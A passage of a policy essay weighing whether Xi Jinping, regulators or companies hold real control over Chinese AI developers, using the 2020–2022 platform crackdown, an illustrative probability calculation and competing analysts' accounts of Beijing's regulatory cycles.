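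They can also put pressure on a developer without using any of these laws. By mid-2025, according to press reports cited by the Carnegie Endowment, authorities in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders at the time, so the officials' influence did not come from owning a stake. These officials worked for a provincial government, which is not among the usual candidates for control of an AI company.

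Government enthusiasm for a technology does not protect it from regulators either. Beijing has promoted driverless cars, and Chinese carmakers expected approval for some autonomous systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. Then three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's driver-assistance mode, and regulators slowed the approvals, according to the New York Times report in The Star. This example is closer to frontier AI than a share sale is, because officials held back an AI product that the leadership wanted. But they only delayed it, and a car crash is easier to recognise as a warning than a flaw inside a language model.

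Fear among founders is harder to measure. Sacha Halter's commentary in Le Grand Continent, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), noted that Chinese technology executives stayed quiet in September 2026 while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress at the frontier. A Chinese founder who remembers Ma's speech has an obvious reason not to lecture the government about a whole industry. But Chinese founders also have less reason to want a slowdown, because most of them are still trying to catch up with the Americans. Their silence could come from fear, ambition or both.

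The policy researcher Samm Sacks attended the Shanghai conference and described officials speaking in careful, general terms that companies would interpret and might benefit from following. Such hints are the mildest form of steering power. Platform companies learned to look for guidance in them after 2021, and the AI start-ups are too young to have operated any other way.

### Why AI might be different

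The most important difference is the expertise required. The Shanghai exchange could halt Ant's listing without understanding how Ant chose its borrowers. A government that wanted to run a frontier model would need data centres, chips and people who understood the system. A modest team could probably copy a finished model and operate it, but training a better one takes the researchers who built the last one. They would have to work willingly, and a government can't ensure that by using travel controls to keep them in China.

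The state does have its own experts. Zhou Bowen, who briefed Li Qiang's study session in February, heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Experts like him could help officials question a developer or take over an existing model. It is much less clear that they could replace DeepSeek's or Alibaba's teams, and the crackdown did not test this. Even at Ant, where they went furthest, regulators let the existing managers keep running Alipay.

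Halting an AI developer would also do the government more harm than halting a platform would. The news site Jiemian reported that on 30 July 2026 the Politburo promised to push further with "AI Plus", its drive to spread AI through the economy. In the April 2025 session Xi spoke of winning superiority in the field. A long suspension of all Chinese developers would hand an advantage to the United States, so a threat to impose one would not be very credible. Officials can still punish one developer without losing much, because several others are training similar models and would take its customers. Each company is therefore weaker against the state than the industry as a whole, much as each platform was.

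Officials could also intervene more because they value AI highly. If they come to see a model as a strategic asset, they may want closer control over it, even though they don't want to stop it. The crackdown offers little guidance here, because officials don't seem to have wanted to run ride-hailing apps for reasons of national power.

Publishing a model's weights weakens the veto. The CAC could cut Didi off from new users, but it could not take back an open model that people had already downloaded. The developer also loses some operating control, since it can no longer decide who uses the model or for what.

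This difference may shrink. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in the DigiChina forum that companies might stop publishing their best models because training is getting more expensive, so they need the revenue from closed models, and because powerful open models are more dangerous to release. She also expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release. If both happened, Chinese AI would become more like the platform industry, with products that a regulator can inspect and switch off.

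Finally, the security services and the army played little visible part in the crackdown between 2020 and 2022. The state security and police ministries joined the inspection of Didi, but the CAC led the case and issued the fine. Frontier models interest these bodies for different reasons. A model that finds weaknesses in software, as Anthropic's Mythos does, is useful to an intelligence service. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI in an outlet linked to the CAC, repeating phrases from Xi's Shanghai speech.

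An article doesn't show that his ministry has power over any developer, but it does suggest that Xi, the regulators and the companies may not be the only candidates for control of AI. A regulator mostly wants to prevent harm, whereas a security ministry or an army might want to use the model.

### How much should one halted share sale change anyone's mind?

A small calculation helps to separate what the crackdown settles from what it leaves open. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose someone starts with no opinion and gives each of the three candidates an equal chance of being in control. She then asks how likely a halted listing like Ant's would have been in each case:

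- If Xi were in control, 80%, since he could stop any listing he disliked.
- If the regulators were in control, 60%, since they had reasons to act but also reasons to let the sale go ahead.
- If the companies were in control, 5%, since a company would hardly let officials cancel its own sale.

Because the starting chances are equal, she can divide each figure by the total of 145:

Xi: 80 ÷ 145 = 55%

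Regulators: 60 ÷ 145 = 41%

Companies: 5 ÷ 145 = 3%

The companies' chance falls from 33% to 3%. The odds between Xi and the regulators only move from even to four to three, because both explanations predicted a halted listing fairly well. To tell them apart, she would need evidence that one explanation predicts and the other doesn't, such as Xi's commission approving the tutoring ban two months before it was published.

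The Ant, Alibaba and Didi cases belonged to one campaign, and once regulators had moved against Ant, further cases were much more likely whoever was in charge. Repeating the calculation for Alibaba and Didi as if the cases were independent would therefore wrongly push the companies' chance down to about 0.02%.

The calculation also assumes that being in control means being able to stop a company. If control instead means running the technology from day to day, a company can have it and still be unable to save its share sale, so a halted listing is no longer surprising if the companies are in control. Raising the probability of a halt in that case from 5% to 70% brings the total to 210. The probability that the companies are in control is then 70 ÷ 210, or 33%, the same as at the start.

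Our reader may think there is only an even chance that the pattern of 2020 still applies to AI. If she would otherwise know nothing and give each outcome one third, her overall chance for the companies is halfway between 3.4% and 33.3%, or about 18%.

| Question | Xi | Regulators | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a platform company? | 55% | 41% | 3% |
| Who could stop an AI developer, if the old pattern has an even chance of holding? | 44% | 37% | 18% |
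| Who ran a platform company's technology? | 38% | 29% | 33% |

Other evidence strongly suggests that platform companies ran their own technology. For instance, Alibaba's engineers went on writing its search algorithm after the fine. The one chance in three in the last row doesn't count against this, because the halted listing is almost no evidence about who ran the technology. Different assumptions would give different percentages, but the top row would change much only if a halted listing were fairly likely under company control. Even if that likelihood were 20%, the companies would have only one chance in eight in that row.

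### Cycles, stages and fear

Writers on Chinese AI policy have their own accounts of when the state tightens its grip. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing imposes control when it feels technologically strong and encourages growth when it feels behind. It divides the years since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Science ministry |
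| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, and ahead in facial recognition | 8.4% growth in 2021 | CAC |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | CAC and NDRC |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Not yet clear |

According to this theory, the crackdown was possible partly because leaders believed that Chinese AI companies were strong enough to survive it. The timing doesn't quite fit, because officials halted Ant's listing in November 2020, before they could have known that growth would rebound from 2.3% in 2020 to 8.4%. Confidence in facial recognition also seems an odd reason to restrict a lender. The theory explains the rules on recommendation algorithms better than it explains the action against Ant.

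Carnegie found the present era hard to predict because technological confidence and economic growth now suggest different policies. Its table of eras may help, because in 2017 growth was steady but Chinese AI was behind, and policy was lenient. If confidence in the technology matters more than growth, Beijing should now be tightening. In 2026 it has tightened controls on people and technology that might leave the country, but the CAC has cleared chatbots faster than before and Xi has encouraged open source. Beijing seems more worried about losing its technology than about its companies growing too powerful at home.

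In Angela Huyue Zhang's pyramid model, lenient regulation turns harsh only after a crisis. Under Carnegie's account, control would tighten as Chinese models improve, with or without a crisis. Lu's comments on the Shanghai speech give this second account some support. She thought Beijing had treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and paid it more attention as they neared the frontier. So far, though, the change is mostly in what leaders say.

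The last column of the table may be the most useful for the question of control. The leading agency changed as the leadership's priorities did, from the science ministry to the CAC, which then had to share influence with the NDRC. If regulators held power independently, the CAC would probably have defended its position better. Carnegie also describes the CAC as having competed successfully for its role, so agencies probably compete for power, but the leadership's priorities help decide which of them wins.

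Haiqing Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026) gives a less dramatic picture. Yu borrows an official slogan, in which the government builds the stage and companies put on the show, and calls the result "managed pluralism". The state provides or shapes what every developer needs, and companies then compete with one another. A national project begun in 2022 moves computing to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. Government procurement rules and tax breaks guarantee Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand. Provinces and cities compete to attract talent, so no single authority directs the state's part.

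Yu's account identifies one way AI developers depend on the state more than the platforms did. Taobao needed licences and customers, while a developer training a large model needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, and the state influences the supply of both. This gives the state strong steering power that the crackdown would not have revealed. But her slogan about the stage describes periods when the state and companies agree, so it doesn't explain who prevails when the state objects to what companies do. It is also how the government prefers to describe itself. Xi similarly told both study sessions that companies take the lead while the state supports and supervises them.

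In a commentary in Le Grand Continent, Halter argues that American executives worry about AI running out of control, while the Communist Party worries mainly about losing its hold on politics. If he is right, the leadership would accept large economic losses to prevent an AI system from weakening the Party, just as it has never relaxed political censorship for the sake of growth. He relies mainly on an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen's job is to look for threats, so the article may overstate how worried the rest of the leadership is. The CAC's focus on politically sensitive answers is better evidence for Halter's view, because it shows what officials check when they have limited time.

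The three accounts imply different official responses if a Chinese developer trained a model far ahead of its competitors' and kept it for internal use, which the rules on generative AI exempt. Carnegie's cycle suggests that officials would feel confident and impose more control. On Yu's account, they would probably keep supplying electricity and chips and wait for products to spread through the economy. On Halter's, they would want to know very soon whether the model could be turned against the Party, and might be unwilling to leave it in private hands.
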